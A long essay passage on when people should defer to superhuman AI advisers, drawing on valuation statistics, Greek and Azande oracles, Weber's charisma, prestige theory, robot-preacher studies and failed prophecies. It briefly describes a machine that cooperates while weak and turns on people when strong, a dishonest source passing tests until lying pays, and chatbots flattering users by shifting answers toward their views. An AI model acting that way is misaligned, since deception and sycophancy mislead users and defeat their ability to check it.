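A calculation helps show when preemption is right. Suppose Anna is selling her house. She thinks it is worth $300,000, and a valuation program estimates $320,000. Her estimates are typically wrong by $10,000 and the program's by $5,000. Statisticians call these figures standard errors and their squares variances. With the errors measured in thousands of dollars, Anna's variance is 100 and the program's is 25.

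Assume for now that neither tends to guess too high or too low and that their mistakes are unrelated. The best weight to put on the program is then Anna's variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

She should therefore move 80% of the way from her figure to the program's, to $316,000. This reduces her typical error to about $4,500, slightly less than the program's $5,000. She would be slightly less accurate if she deferred completely, even though the program is twice as accurate as she is. Raz's argument works better for yes-or-no questions, where she cannot choose an answer in between.

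In practice their mistakes are likely to be related, because both have looked at the prices of the same houses nearby. If P is the person's standard error, M is the machine's and r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the machine is:

(P² − rPM) / (P² + M² − 2rPM)

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to (100 − 25) / (125 − 50) = 1, so Anna's own estimate adds nothing and she should adopt the program's figure. Standard errors of 10 and 5 produce this correlation if she has seen only part of the program's evidence and both make the best use of what they have, because her estimate then behaves like the program's with some extra error added. So preemption is correct in the case Grundmann describes, where the expert has taken account of everything the layperson knows. If Anna knows about the damp in the cellar and the program doesn't, she again has something to contribute.

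Now suppose that their mistakes are unrelated but the program belongs to an estate agency, which has secretly shifted all its valuations by $15,000. High valuations win customers and low ones sell houses quickly, so Anna may suspect a bias of about this size without knowing its direction. She can't correct for the bias without knowing its direction, so she has to add its square to the program's variance, which rises from 25 to 250. The best weight on the program falls to 100/350, or about 0.29.

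| Situation | Best weight on the program | Anna's typical error at that weight | Her typical error if she adopts its figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 0.80 | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.00 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Unrelated mistakes, hidden bias of $15,000 | 0.29 | $8,500 | $15,800 |

The program has as much information about houses in the last row as in the first. If Anna suspects nothing and adopts its figure, her typical error will be larger than the $10,000 she would have alone. Even if she gave its figure a weight of 0.8, her typical error would be $12,800.

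Superior knowledge is a good reason to defer to a source only if the source is also honest. Bostrom's principle is about what a superintelligence would believe, but people would have only what it told them. Elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, he warns of a machine that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. People can test a source with questions whose answers they already know, as Herodotus says King Croesus did with the oracles. Such a test can expose ignorance, but a dishonest source can pass it by telling the truth until it would benefit from lying.

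Flattery distorts the calculation differently. Suppose the program's estimate would be $320,000, but it answers $310,000 after learning that Anna thinks $300,000. If she knew that it had split the difference, she could work out that the best estimate was still $316,000, which is further from her own view than the program's answer is. But she would not know how far it had shifted, so she would do better to ask for its figure before giving hers.

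### Deferring about right and wrong

Most people would trust a machine more readily about the price of a house than about whether it is wrong to leave a husband. Suppose Anna's sister asks why leaving would be wrong, and Anna can say only that the chatbot told her so. That answer would be fine if the question were about the boiling point of mercury. But even if Anna's moral belief is true, she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to her children or work out what it implies when a friend's marriage is in trouble.

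Zagzebski accepts part of this objection. She thinks people can take moral beliefs on authority, as they can other beliefs, but cannot get moral understanding from testimony, though other people can help them towards it. In *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, Kallestrup and Cavasin report the philosopher Ernest Sosa's view that people seek first-hand insight into questions of value and defer to authorities for useful information. They find this division too simple, and Anna's case suggests why. She has to decide what to do about her marriage whether or not she ever gains much insight into it, and a true belief without understanding may be better than a false one.

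Some people may also have moral expertise. Lackey rejects preemption but admits that the case for deferring can look strong here. Someone who is bad at noticing sexist remarks, but has a colleague who is excellent at it, would surely do worse by mixing the colleague's judgement with her own than by deferring. Lackey quotes the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who argues that moral advice is useful because it ends reflection. If someone fears she is biased, more thinking may not cure the bias and may only give her excuses. Anna, who half wants to leave, could easily be in that position. If some people are better than others at moral judgements, a machine might in principle be better than anyone.

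The harder problem is finding out whether an adviser is reliable. A patient can compare a doctor's diagnosis with what happens next, but the philosopher Sarah McGrath argues, in a passage that Lackey quotes, that moral expertise has no comparable independent check. Nobody can measure a moral adviser's typical error, so people can't work out how much weight to give the advice. The philosopher John Cottingham raised a related worry, that accidents of history have shaped the moral sense with which people pick out the wise. Zagzebski replies that people can still recognise the wisdom of Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha after many centuries.

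If people test a machine against their own moral convictions, it will score best when it agrees with them, and then they will learn little from it. Most citizens of ancient Athens would have thought it absurd for a machine to condemn slavery. If a machine today condemned something nearly everyone does, it might be just as right, or it might be broken, and people would have trouble telling which.

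People can still partly check moral advice by looking for contradictions, correcting the facts that an argument relies on, and asking again to see whether the verdict changes. ChatGPT failed that last test in 2023, when it argued on both sides of the same dilemma, but an adviser with consistently bad values would pass it. Lackey suggests that even when people cannot tell which adviser is right, they can tell which one explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. This is reasonable advice about a hospital's ethics consultant, but it helps less with chatbots, because a model trained to please can learn to sound patient and fair-minded whether or not its judgement is good.

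Some questions may have no single right answer for the machine to give. Grundmann's case for preemption no longer holds if the evidence allows more than one rational response. Two thoughtful people, for example, may weigh a promise against their own happiness differently without either making a mistake.

Even a machine that was right about morality might be alarming to obey. Bostrom considered building one that did whatever was morally right, but saw that this might require it to replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. He wondered whether it could do nearly as much good while leaving people the Milky Way. He also discussed a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, under which the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This would tie the machine's conclusions to human wishes, but people would still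 have to trust it to work out those wishes correctly.

Anna can reasonably give a good chatbot a lot of weight on the factual parts of her question about her marriage. It probably knows more than she does about how children fare after a divorce and what a court is likely to decide. She has better evidence about the marriage itself, since she has lived in it for years and could type only a fraction of what she knows. She might most like the chatbot to decide whether her happiness should count for more than her promise, but that is the part on which it has no track record she could check.

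## What did people gain and lose by consulting oracles?

An oracle was a place or procedure that people consulted for answers they believed came from a higher source. Croesus, who ruled Lydia in what is now western Turkey in the sixth century BC, tested seven oracles before he trusted one about a war. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (Godley's translation, 1920), he sent envoys to each of them with orders to ask, on the hundredth day after leaving his capital, what the king was doing at that moment. That day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid, which he thought nobody could guess. The priestess at Delphi, in central Greece, answered in verse that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb, with bronze under it and bronze over it.

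This was a good test, because only Croesus knew the answer and a guess was unlikely to be right. He decided that Delphi and the oracle of Amphiaraus had both passed, although Herodotus could not find out what the second had answered. Croesus worshipped when he heard the Delphic reply, and he sent a fortune in gold to Apollo, the god of Delphi.

Croesus then asked both oracles whether he should attack Persia. Both replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost, destroying his own empire. When he sent messengers to complain, the priestess replied that he should have asked which empire the god meant, and Croesus agreed that the mistake was his.

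Croesus tested whether the priestess could perceive a distant event in the present, then relied on her to predict the future. Lack and colleagues warn of the same leap from success at one task to general competence. Her answer about the tortoise could have been wrong in countless ways, but her prediction that a great empire would fall was likely to come true whoever won the war. Croesus could have noticed this before the war by asking what outcome would prove the prediction false.

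### What people usually asked at Delphi

The story is probably a legend, at least in its details. The classicist Joseph Fontenrose catalogued the recorded responses in a 1978 book and separated those reported within living memory from those found only in later writers. In a 1979 letter to The New York Review of Books, he argued that no verifiable response from any oracle resembles the ones in Herodotus. The well-attested responses are mostly plain instructions and statements.

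The historian Peter Green replied that Fontenrose's argument was circular. Few contemporary records survive from 750 to 450 BC, when Delphi was at its most influential, so Fontenrose's method makes nearly everything from that period look spurious. Green has a point about the missing records, but their absence doesn't show that the priestess smelled the tortoise. The story is better evidence of how Greeks in Herodotus's time thought about trusting an oracle. They evidently knew that a source could pass a hard test and still mislead.

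Cities sent envoys to Delphi and private people came for themselves, usually on one day a month outside winter. They paid a fee, offered a sacrifice, entered Apollo's temple and put their question to the priestess, the Pythia. Fontenrose concluded that she spoke clearly and directly to them, according to the University of California Press summary of his book *The Delphic Oracle*, whereas popular accounts have her raving under the influence of vapours. Plutarch, a priest at Delphi around AD 100, wrote that private visitors in his day asked whether to marry, sail or lend money, while cities asked about crops, herds and public health.

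Fontenrose thought people mostly went to Delphi for approval and directions. Someone who asks whether it would be better to do a certain thing has already thought of doing it, so people did much of their deliberating before the visit. In 352 BC the Athenians could not agree whether to lease out some sacred land or leave it uncultivated. They wrote the two options on pieces of tin, wrapped them in wool, and sealed one in a gold jar and the other in a silver jar without knowing which was which. Their envoys asked the Pythia only which jar to follow. She didn't know what each jar held either, so she couldn't favour one side. The jar she chose held the option of leaving the land uncultivated.

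### The wooden wall

The Athenians had a more urgent question in 480 BC, when the Persian king Xerxes was marching on Greece. The Pythia told their envoys to flee to the ends of the earth, in verses that Herodotus quotes. They went back with suppliants' branches, as a leading citizen of Delphi advised, and refused to leave without a better oracle. The Pythia then promised that a wooden wall would save them, but added that "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, would bring death to women's sons.

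The envoys wrote this down and took it home, where the citizens argued about it. Some older men thought the wooden wall was the Acropolis, the citadel of Athens, because a thorn hedge had once surrounded it. Others thought it was the fleet. The professional interpreters of oracles took the line about Salamis as a prophecy of defeat at sea and wanted everyone to abandon the region. Themistocles, a rising politician, replied that the god would have called Salamis cruel rather than divine if the dead were going to be Athenians. Herodotus reports that the citizens preferred his advice to the interpreters'. They resolved to fight at sea, and the Greeks won at Salamis.

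Themistocles probably didn't get his strategy from Delphi. He had already persuaded the city to spend its silver on warships, and he read the verses to suit that plan. But the oracle gave him and his opponents a text they all accepted as authoritative, and left them to debate what it meant. The Athenians deferred to the oracle only in this very limited way, but doing so still harmed the few who insisted that the wooden wall was on the Acropolis. They barricaded themselves there behind timber, and the Persians killed them.

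Fontenrose also doubted that these verses were genuine, and somebody may have written or improved them after the battle. Even so, Herodotus expected Greek readers to find it normal for citizens to overrule a god's official interpreters.

### Asking the poison

The Azande, who live around the watershed between the Nile and the Congo, consulted oracles far more often. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the late 1920s and published *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* in 1937. According to the abridged Portuguese edition, *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (Evans-Pritchard, 2005), the occasions on which a man was expected to consult the poison oracle included illness, a daughter's marriage, a long journey and a move to a new home. Princes also used it to predict what the British district commissioner would do.

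The poison, *benge*, was a red powder made from a forest creeper, and a chemist in England found it resembled strychnine. Men usually met at the edge of the fields early in the morning. An operator mixed the powder with water and squeezed the liquid into a chick's beak. A questioner then spoke to the poison inside the bird, sometimes for several minutes, setting out the facts as he would to a prince's court. He might ask the poison to kill the bird if a certain man had committed adultery and to spare it if the man was innocent.

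A serious question needed a second bird. The questioner asked the poison to confirm a true verdict by sparing this bird if the first had died, or killing it if the first had lived. The verdict was valid only if one bird died and the other survived. The percentages below come from an invented example in which the poison kills 70% of birds regardless of the question.

| First bird | Second bird | Verdict | How often |
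|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Survives | Guilty | 21% |
| Survives | Dies | Innocent | 21% |
| Dies | Dies | None | 49% |
| Survives | Survives | None | 9% |

If the poison is too strong, most consultations fail, but the procedure still makes those that succeed as likely to acquit as to convict. The mathematician John von Neumann later proposed the same method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. With poison, it works only if the birds are alike and the operator doesn't use the dose to steer the outcome.

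But an oracle that works like a fair coin can't distinguish the guilty from the innocent. If 10 out of 100 men accused of adultery were guilty, it would on average convict 5 of the guilty and 45 of the innocent. The second bird protected people from a bad batch of poison, but the Azande mistook this for a check on whether the verdict was true. In the two sessions that Evans-Pritchard recorded bird by bird, 8 of 16 birds died, about what one would expect from a coin.

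### Explaining the failures

In one session, the men asked whether Bamina would die if he moved to a certain settlement. The bird survived, meaning he would not. The second bird also survived, which contradicted the first answer. One man suggested that the oracle was tired, like a chief who had been hearing cases for hours. Another thought the contradiction was its way of warning Bamina about some serious misfortune other than death. The group took the result as a bad sign and began discussing who might be threatening him.

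Evans-Pritchard called such explanations secondary elaborations of belief. They explain a failure in terms of the belief, so the belief survives. The philosopher Mounce (1973), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, mentions others that the Azande used when an oracle's answer proved false: the poison was bad, the operator was unclean, or sorcery had interfered.

The Azande knew that some batches of poison were stronger than others, and they distrusted any that killed every bird or none. But they had no interest in experiments and didn't waste good poison on them. When Evans-Pritchard asked one man what would happen if the operator kept giving poison to a bird that ought to live, the man supposed that it would eventually burst. He didn't accept that the extra poison would kill it, unless somebody reversed the question put to the oracle.

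Another philosopher, Peter Winch, had argued that the oracle's answers were not predictions, since people went on consulting it whatever happened. If so, it would make no sense to call the Azande's trust badly calibrated. Mounce replied that people who weren't expecting a true answer would have no need to explain a false one. He also compared the use of a second bird to checking whether a witness is reliable, and such a check makes sense only if there is a fact to find out. Mounce seems right about illness and adultery, though some consultations may also have reassured people whatever the answer was.

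### Did oracles do people any good?

Even an oracle that knows nothing could be useful if it gets people to stop arguing. The historian Robert Parker made a similar argument about Greek cities in *Greek States and Greek Oracles* (1985). A god outside the city could lend authority to a decision that no faction would have accepted from its rivals. The example of the sealed jars fits this well, since the question was about sacred land and settling it mattered more to the citizens than which answer they got.

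Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison, ran his household by the oracle's verdicts, and found this as satisfactory as any other way he knew of managing his affairs. Visitors could leave before dawn without saying goodbye and cause no offence, because their hosts assumed an oracle had advised it. In the second recorded session, a man called Mekana learned from the oracle that his wife was in danger from women in her grandfather's household. He asked his father-in-law to have all of them blow water as a sign of goodwill, which ended the family quarrel without singling anyone out.

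An anthropologist who ran his household by the oracle faced less risk than the Azande did, because he could leave. The oracle also caused some of the trouble it settled. The Azande attributed nearly every death to witchcraft, and before colonial rule a verdict from a prince's oracle made a named person liable for the death. Assigning blame this way relieved the accuser at the expense of the accused, whose best defence was to ask for another consultation. In some important cases involving princes, the operators gave the oracle's poison to enslaved boys instead of chickens.

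The benefits also went mainly to those who controlled the procedure. Only a few old and important women could use the poison oracle, and husbands used it to accuse their wives of adultery. Poison and chickens were expensive, so young men depended on their elders to consult the oracle for them, and the elders could put a young man's name to it without his consent. Evans-Pritchard thought this was one of the main sources of older men's prestige.

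Later anthropologists have also questioned whether oracles kept the peace. Geschiere, rereading the book after 55 years, was struck by how orderly its picture of witchcraft and oracles is compared with more recent studies, which emphasise uncertainty and disorder. Markó reports in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* that *benge* has since vanished and the Azande have adopted a neighbouring people's oracle, in which the operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the verdict from where and how it falls. Markó argues that people need powerful oracles most in times of upheaval, when public accusations of witchcraft increase. This suggests that people do want a way to settle such accusations. But chiefs now use paperwork to control the new oracle and extend their power as judges.

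Some scholars have suggested that oracles helped by making choices random. In 1957 the sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore discussed the Naskapi hunters of Labrador, who heated a caribou's shoulder blade and chose where to hunt from the cracks. He proposed that this stopped them from returning too often to places where they had recently succeeded, which would have taught the animals to avoid those places. But Moore did not compare the catches of hunters who used bones with those of hunters who didn't. Randomness is useful when a choice needs to be unpredictable or when the options are about equally good, but it is of little use for finding out facts, such as who committed adultery.

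### Oracles and chatbots

Unlike all these oracles, a capable machine such as Anna's chatbot is often right for reasons that people can test, and this difference matters more than the similarities. Poison in a chicken has no connection with what somebody's wife did last week, but a model that has learned from medical records may pick up real connections between symptoms and diseases. Microsoft could score MAI-DxO on hundreds of known cases, whereas Croesus tested his oracles with one question. Software can check a proof regardless of who or what found it. Someone who relies on a machine for the kinds of questions it has been tested on in these ways isn't doing what the Azande did.

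The resemblance is closer when nobody can check whether the answers are right. If Anna asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, she is in much the same position as a visitor to Delphi who asked whether to marry. The Greeks had one advantage over her, which was that they debated the answers to public questions in public. Themistocles and his opponents argued over what the same verses meant in front of the people who would have to row the ships. Anna reads her answer alone, and if it puzzles her, she asks the chatbot to explain it. Like the Athenian envoys, she can also ask again until she gets an answer she likes, and she doesn't have to tell anyone how many times she tried.

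Private access has benefits too. A Zande woman could not consult the poison oracle about her husband, and a poor young man needed an elder's help to consult it. Anna needs only a phone, and no elder can ask the chatbot about her and then punish her based on its reply. That protection would disappear if courts or employers began to treat a chatbot's verdict about her as proof.

Ownership is harder to compare. Zande princes appointed the men who consulted their oracles, and a dishonest appointee could ruin innocent people by misreporting a verdict. Around 491 BC the Spartan king Cleomenes got the Pythia to declare that his fellow king was illegitimate, and she lost her office when this came out. The historian Ernst Badian, whose argument Green describes, thought that believers could explain away any number of false answers but would stop asking political questions once they saw blatant manipulation.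 A company that owns a chatbot can change the answers millions of people get at once, even unintentionally, as OpenAI's trouble with flattery showed. Outsiders can at least ask the model the same questions before and after a change and compare the answers.

Anna could partly protect herself with a method like the sealed jars. The chatbot needs the facts, so she can't hide the whole question, but she can hide which side she is on. She could describe the marriage in the third person, or write the account once as herself and once as her husband would, and see whether the advice changes. This would guard against flattery, but not against a bias the chatbot has no matter who is asking.

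Chatbot users have their own explanations for errors: the prompt was badly worded, the model was old, or it needed more time to think. People in every society make excuses for sources they trust, and *Revisiting the Azande* points out that Evans-Pritchard meant his argument to apply to the British as well. Some of the chatbot users' excuses are correct. Stronger models, for example, did better on Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. Such excuses can also be shown to be wrong. If someone blames the prompt, a better one can be tried on questions with known answers and the mistakes counted.

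Anna has no such test for her marriage. If she follows the chatbot's advice and regrets it, she may decide she described her husband badly, and she could explain away any bad advice in the same way.

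## How do leaders come to be followed without question, and could a machine be followed that way?

When an oracle's answer proved false, believers could blame the poison or the operator. Followers make similar excuses for leaders, but leaders also give orders. To explain why people accept such orders as rightful, the German sociologist Max Weber described three kinds of legitimate authority in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death. The last column below extends his scheme to machines.

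| Kind of authority | Why people obey | Example | How a machine might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | The ruler's position has always existed | A village elder | Families consult the same system for generations |
| Legal | Valid rules give an office the right to decide | A tax inspector | A law makes a program's decisions binding |
| Charismatic | Followers believe the leader has extraordinary gifts | A prophet | Users believe the machine has extraordinary gifts |

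Real leaders usually combine these. An elected president holds a legal office and may also have devoted admirers.

A machine that knows more than anyone else is not necessarily charismatic. Weber thought bureaucracies also rule largely through knowledge, which they get from technical training and their own files. An official who follows a program's advice because her department's rules require it is obeying the rules, and she may not admire the program at all.

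### Charisma without a crowd

Weber used "charisma" for a quality that leads followers to treat someone as having supernatural or at least exceptional powers. His examples included prophets, war heroes and shamans, as well as Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who Weber thought might have been a swindler. In Weber's account, a leader's authority came from the followers' belief in these powers, whether or not they were real. A machine could therefore have charismatic authority without any inner life. In his work on religion, Weber also wrote that objects can have charisma.

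In *The Guru in Your Pocket* (2026), first published as *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader*, Shipley argues that chatbots can acquire something like this authority. Shipley, a scholar of religion at Michigan State University, accepts that AI has no charisma in the usual sense. But a chatbot replies almost instantly, adapts to users' circumstances and remembers their earlier requests. It will also tell them what their suffering means, although that question has no objectively correct answer. Over time, users may come to see it as a uniquely perceptive guide. Shipley's main claim is that AI can play this part without a stage, a church or disciples, by winning people over one at a time.

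The potential audience is large. Shipley cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Some users already behave as Shipley describes, such as those in Sharma and colleagues' data who called Claude "guru". But people also find good therapists perceptive, and Weber's idea of charisma involved more than seeming perceptive.

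Weber's charismatic leader has a mission and regards recognition as people's duty. A chatbot usually has no mission, and it stays polite if the user ignores its advice. Weber's followers also form a community, with an inner circle of disciples who may give up ordinary work and live on gifts or plunder. Members see one another's devotion, and anyone who leaves may lose friends as well as a leader. Dictators have gone to great trouble to stage public devotion, which suggests they think the crowd matters. A chatbot user can usually stop consulting it without anyone noticing. Shipley acknowledges that AI has no congregation or shared creed, and that most users don't consider using it a religious experience.

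Charismatic leaders must also keep proving their gift. Prophets must work wonders, warlords must win battles, and their followers must benefit. Weber's example was the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after floods or defeats and could lose his throne if they continued. Superhuman machines would meet this standard unusually well, because they could produce something astonishing whenever anyone asked. But Weber contrasted charisma with everyday routine, so the chatbot may seem less charismatic to Anna because she uses it to shorten her emails as well as to explain what her suffering means.

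Charismatic authority is unstable because leaders must keep proving their gift, and it can end when they die. Followers who want the movement to last have to turn the gift into offices and rules, which Weber called routinization. They may search for a successor using signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for the Dalai Lama, let the leader choose one, or decide that the gift runs in the family. They may also attach the gift to an office, as Catholics do when they accept the sacraments from an uninspiring priest because the Church has ordained him.

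Chatbots go through this process roughly in reverse. They start as the products of companies with staff, rules and monthly fees, the kind of thing Weber thought pure charisma rejected. Some users come to revere them later. The product's name then works a little like an office. Companies often replace a model and keep its name, so people may trust the new version because of what the old one did, much as Catholics respect a new pope before he has done anything. That trust can be misplaced, as it was when OpenAI's update made ChatGPT more flattering.

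Weber would probably have classed today's chatbots with gifted civil servants whom some people privately admire. A machine would be more like the prophets he described if its users found one another, agreed on what they believed it wanted from them, and began to treat doubters as disloyal.

### Copying people who succeed

Weber described charismatic authority but did not explain why people so readily grant others status. In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an evolutionary explanation that distinguishes prestige from dominance. People give way to a dominant person out of fear, but they seek out a prestigious one to learn from him. Novice hunters gather around the best hunter, watch him closely, and give him respect and favours in return. A newcomer who can't yet judge hunting skill can choose whom to learn from by seeing whom the others watch. Novices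 also copy many of the best hunter's habits, including useless ones, because they don't know which ones make him successful.

Some of this applies easily to machines. If people judge a source partly by how many others consult it, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has a large advantage, deserved or not. The tendency to copy too much may also help explain why someone would trust a machine's advice about her husband because it had proved a theorem.

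The idea that people give respect in return for being taught is harder to apply to machines. Novices treat a great hunter with respect partly because he could send them away. Anna doesn't have to win her chatbot's favour, and any flattery usually comes from the chatbot. It also has no life she could imitate, as she might imitate a friend with a happy marriage. Prestige therefore gives people a reason to learn from superhuman machines, but not much reason to revere them.

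### Leaders who pay for their beliefs

Learners who believed everything a successful person told them would be easy to deceive. In 2009 Henrich proposed that learners guard against this by looking for credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would be a serious risk or sacrifice for someone who didn't believe what he was saying. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, give his example of a person who says that a blue mushroom is safe and then eats it. Priests who fast or remain celibate show their sincerity in a similar way.

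Henrich's theory implies that a machine will inspire less devotion than a person who preaches the same thing, because a machine can't eat a mushroom to show that it's safe, and has no body to starve or family to give up. Jackson and colleagues tested this prediction in three settings.

Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, has a robot preacher called Mindar, built to look like the deity of mercy. Researchers questioned 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher. They paid each visitor 1,000 yen, about $8, and invited them to give some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard Mindar, 68% gave something, compared with 80% of those who had heard the human. The researchers did not choose which preacher each visitor heard, and only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human's. The gap in donations remained after they adjusted for this difference,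 but the two preachers also gave different sermons.

The researchers had more control at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where a robot preached on some days and a human on others, in random order, using the same text from the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 visitors gave less to the temple on the robot's days and were less willing to hand out the temple's flyers. They rated the robot more than a point less credible than the human on a five-point scale, and thought the temple less credible for using it. But the study lasted only two weeks, so a couple of unusual days could have affected the result.

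In the third test, held online, the researchers showed 274 religious Americans a sermon and told some that a preacher had written it and others that an AI had. In fact, one of the researchers had written it. Participants then imagined hearing it at their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel to their church and their faith. The average was 6.4 out of 10 among those told a preacher had written it and 5.4 among those told an AI had.

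All three results fit Henrich's theory, but they don't show that the lack of sacrifice caused them, because the researchers never varied how much a preacher had given up. The online participants also found the AI less likeable and thought it had much less of a mind. One of the three credibility questions was whether the author believed the sermon. Anyone who thinks programs have no beliefs would have to score the AI low on that question, whatever they thought about sacrifice. The machines also weren't superhuman. Mindar repeats one sermon, and the online experiment took place before ChatGPT came out.

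The studies also put the machine in the preacher's place rather than the god's, and measured people's commitment to an existing religion. It is usually a god's worshippers who fast, and their sacrifices help to persuade other people. If engineers gave up their careers for a machine, or converts gave it their savings, they could make the persuasive sacrifices that the machine can't make itself.

Sacrifice matters less when people can check a source's record. Anna doesn't need a chatbot to eat the mushroom if it has already identified thousands correctly. Questions of faith and value offer no such record, so a sign of sincerity should matter more. Yet some believers seem willing to accept AI without one. *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI* (DeSteno, 2026) discusses surveys on religion and moral advice that DeSteno ran with Zheng and others. He writes that believers in God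 are more inclined to accept AI as a source of "divinely sanctioned knowledge".

This is some evidence against Henrich's prediction, but asking for advice takes much less commitment than devotion. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda makes a similar distinction in a report by Anis (2026), *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI*. He thinks AI may help with information, training and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality".

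### Leaning on something stronger

People may also look for a powerful authority when they feel they have lost control of their own lives. According to compensatory control theory, people find it uncomfortable to see the world as random, so they then put more faith in an outside power that seems to be in control.

*God and the Government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) reports that people asked to recall an event they hadn't controlled expressed more belief in a God who controls events than people asked to recall one they had. The effect disappeared when the researchers described God as a creator instead. In another experiment, lowering people's sense of control made them defend their political system more strongly. Survey data from 67 countries also linked a weaker sense of personal control with more support for government control.

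Kay and other co-authors later argued that God and government can substitute for each other. According to Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010), the research suggests that people turn to God when the government seems unstable, and to the government when their faith in God is shaken. In a study described in Scientific American's *In God We Trust*, the researchers questioned Malaysian students two weeks before and two weeks after the 2008 general election. This comparison can't separate the effect of the government's stability from the effects of everything else that changes around an election.

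If the theory is right, a superhuman machine could become another such substitute. Someone who has just lost a job or received a frightening diagnosis might be especially ready to trust a system that appeared to have everything under control.

The evidence about God is weaker than it first looked. The original experiment had only nine people in each group. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Recalling a lack of control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country. Kay was a co-author, so it is hard to dismiss this as a hostile replication. The paper also reviewed earlier tests of the effect. Combined, these had favoured the theory, but most were small (*On the belief in God* had 47 participants) and their results varied widely.

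Hoogeveen and colleagues found that Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God. The belief could also be what makes people feel less in control. The link did not appear among the Dutch. The researchers had suggested beforehand that a strong welfare state might reduce people's need for God as a source of security. If so, a machine might have less appeal as a protector in countries where people already feel protected.

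The replication did not retest the findings about government, and none of these studies covered machines. Recalling an unpleasant event is much milder than losing a job, so real hardship may still make people look for something powerful to depend on, even if a brief reminder of hardship probably doesn't.

### When the leader is wrong

Weber expected followers to desert a leader who kept failing, but *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a famous study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, seemed to show the opposite. It described a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages. Martin predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. No saucers came, and early that morning she announced a new message that God had called off the flood because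 the group had spread so much light.

The psychologists reported that the committed members kept their faith and began trying to win converts, which they had hardly done before. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. People who have given up a great deal for a belief find it painful to admit that it is false, and persuading others makes it easier to keep believing.

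*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that much of this account is false. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, had published the prophecy in a magazine and sent out press releases. Three days before the expected flood, Riecken himself noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

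The researchers had also influenced what they were supposed to observe. Martin's group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he encouraged this. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, left the house, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as support for the theory. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that called off the flood. Another observer had invented a prophetic dream and faked messages from aliens.

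The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which describes or defends the prediction.

Kelly's evidence is strongest on the early recruiting and the researchers' conduct. The evidence that the failed prophecy alone destroyed the group is weaker, because the leaders also faced the police, a custody case and threats of confinement in a mental hospital. Kelly found no record that Laughead ever formally recanted.

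Part of the original story holds up. Several members held on to the prophecy for at least a few days by reinterpreting it, and Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens. Martin apparently lost the followers who had seen her prophecy fail, but she kept believing in her gift. She later called herself Sister Thedra and attracted new followers, who knew little or nothing about the flood.

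Later studies of other groups generally didn't find the burst of recruiting that Festinger's theory predicted. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that a failed prophecy most often ends the group, and that scholars have missed this partly because surviving groups are easier to study. Kelly also finds that groups fare better if they base their prophecies on a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, than if they rely on a leader's own revelations. The Jehovah's Witnesses fit this pattern. *How Prophecy Succeeds* (Chryssides, 2010) traces how they have repeatedly revised their calculations about the last days, and the organisation still exists.

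Weber's expectation has therefore held up better than Festinger's, at least for failures that are public and easy to date. A chatbot's failures are seldom like that, because its reputation rarely depends on one prediction and its mistakes affect people separately and in private. Anna's neighbour may never hear that the chatbot gave Anna bad advice. Jones and colleagues found that people learn little from a chatbot's mistakes when nobody points them out.

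Like the groups that last, chatbots also benefit from drawing on medicine, law and other sources that people already accept. If Anna finds that a chatbot's claim about divorce is false, she can blame a bad study and keep trusting both the research and the chatbot. She would find it harder to excuse an error by a machine that claimed to have its own revelations and predicted the date of the flood.

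## Were rulers and powerful strangers really worshipped as gods?

Dorothy Martin's followers believed that higher beings sent her messages, but they didn't think she was one herself. Other people have supposedly taken a living ruler or a newcomer for a god. These stories look like good evidence that people worship whatever is far more powerful than they are, and if they do, they might well worship a superhuman machine.

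### Captain Cook in Hawaii

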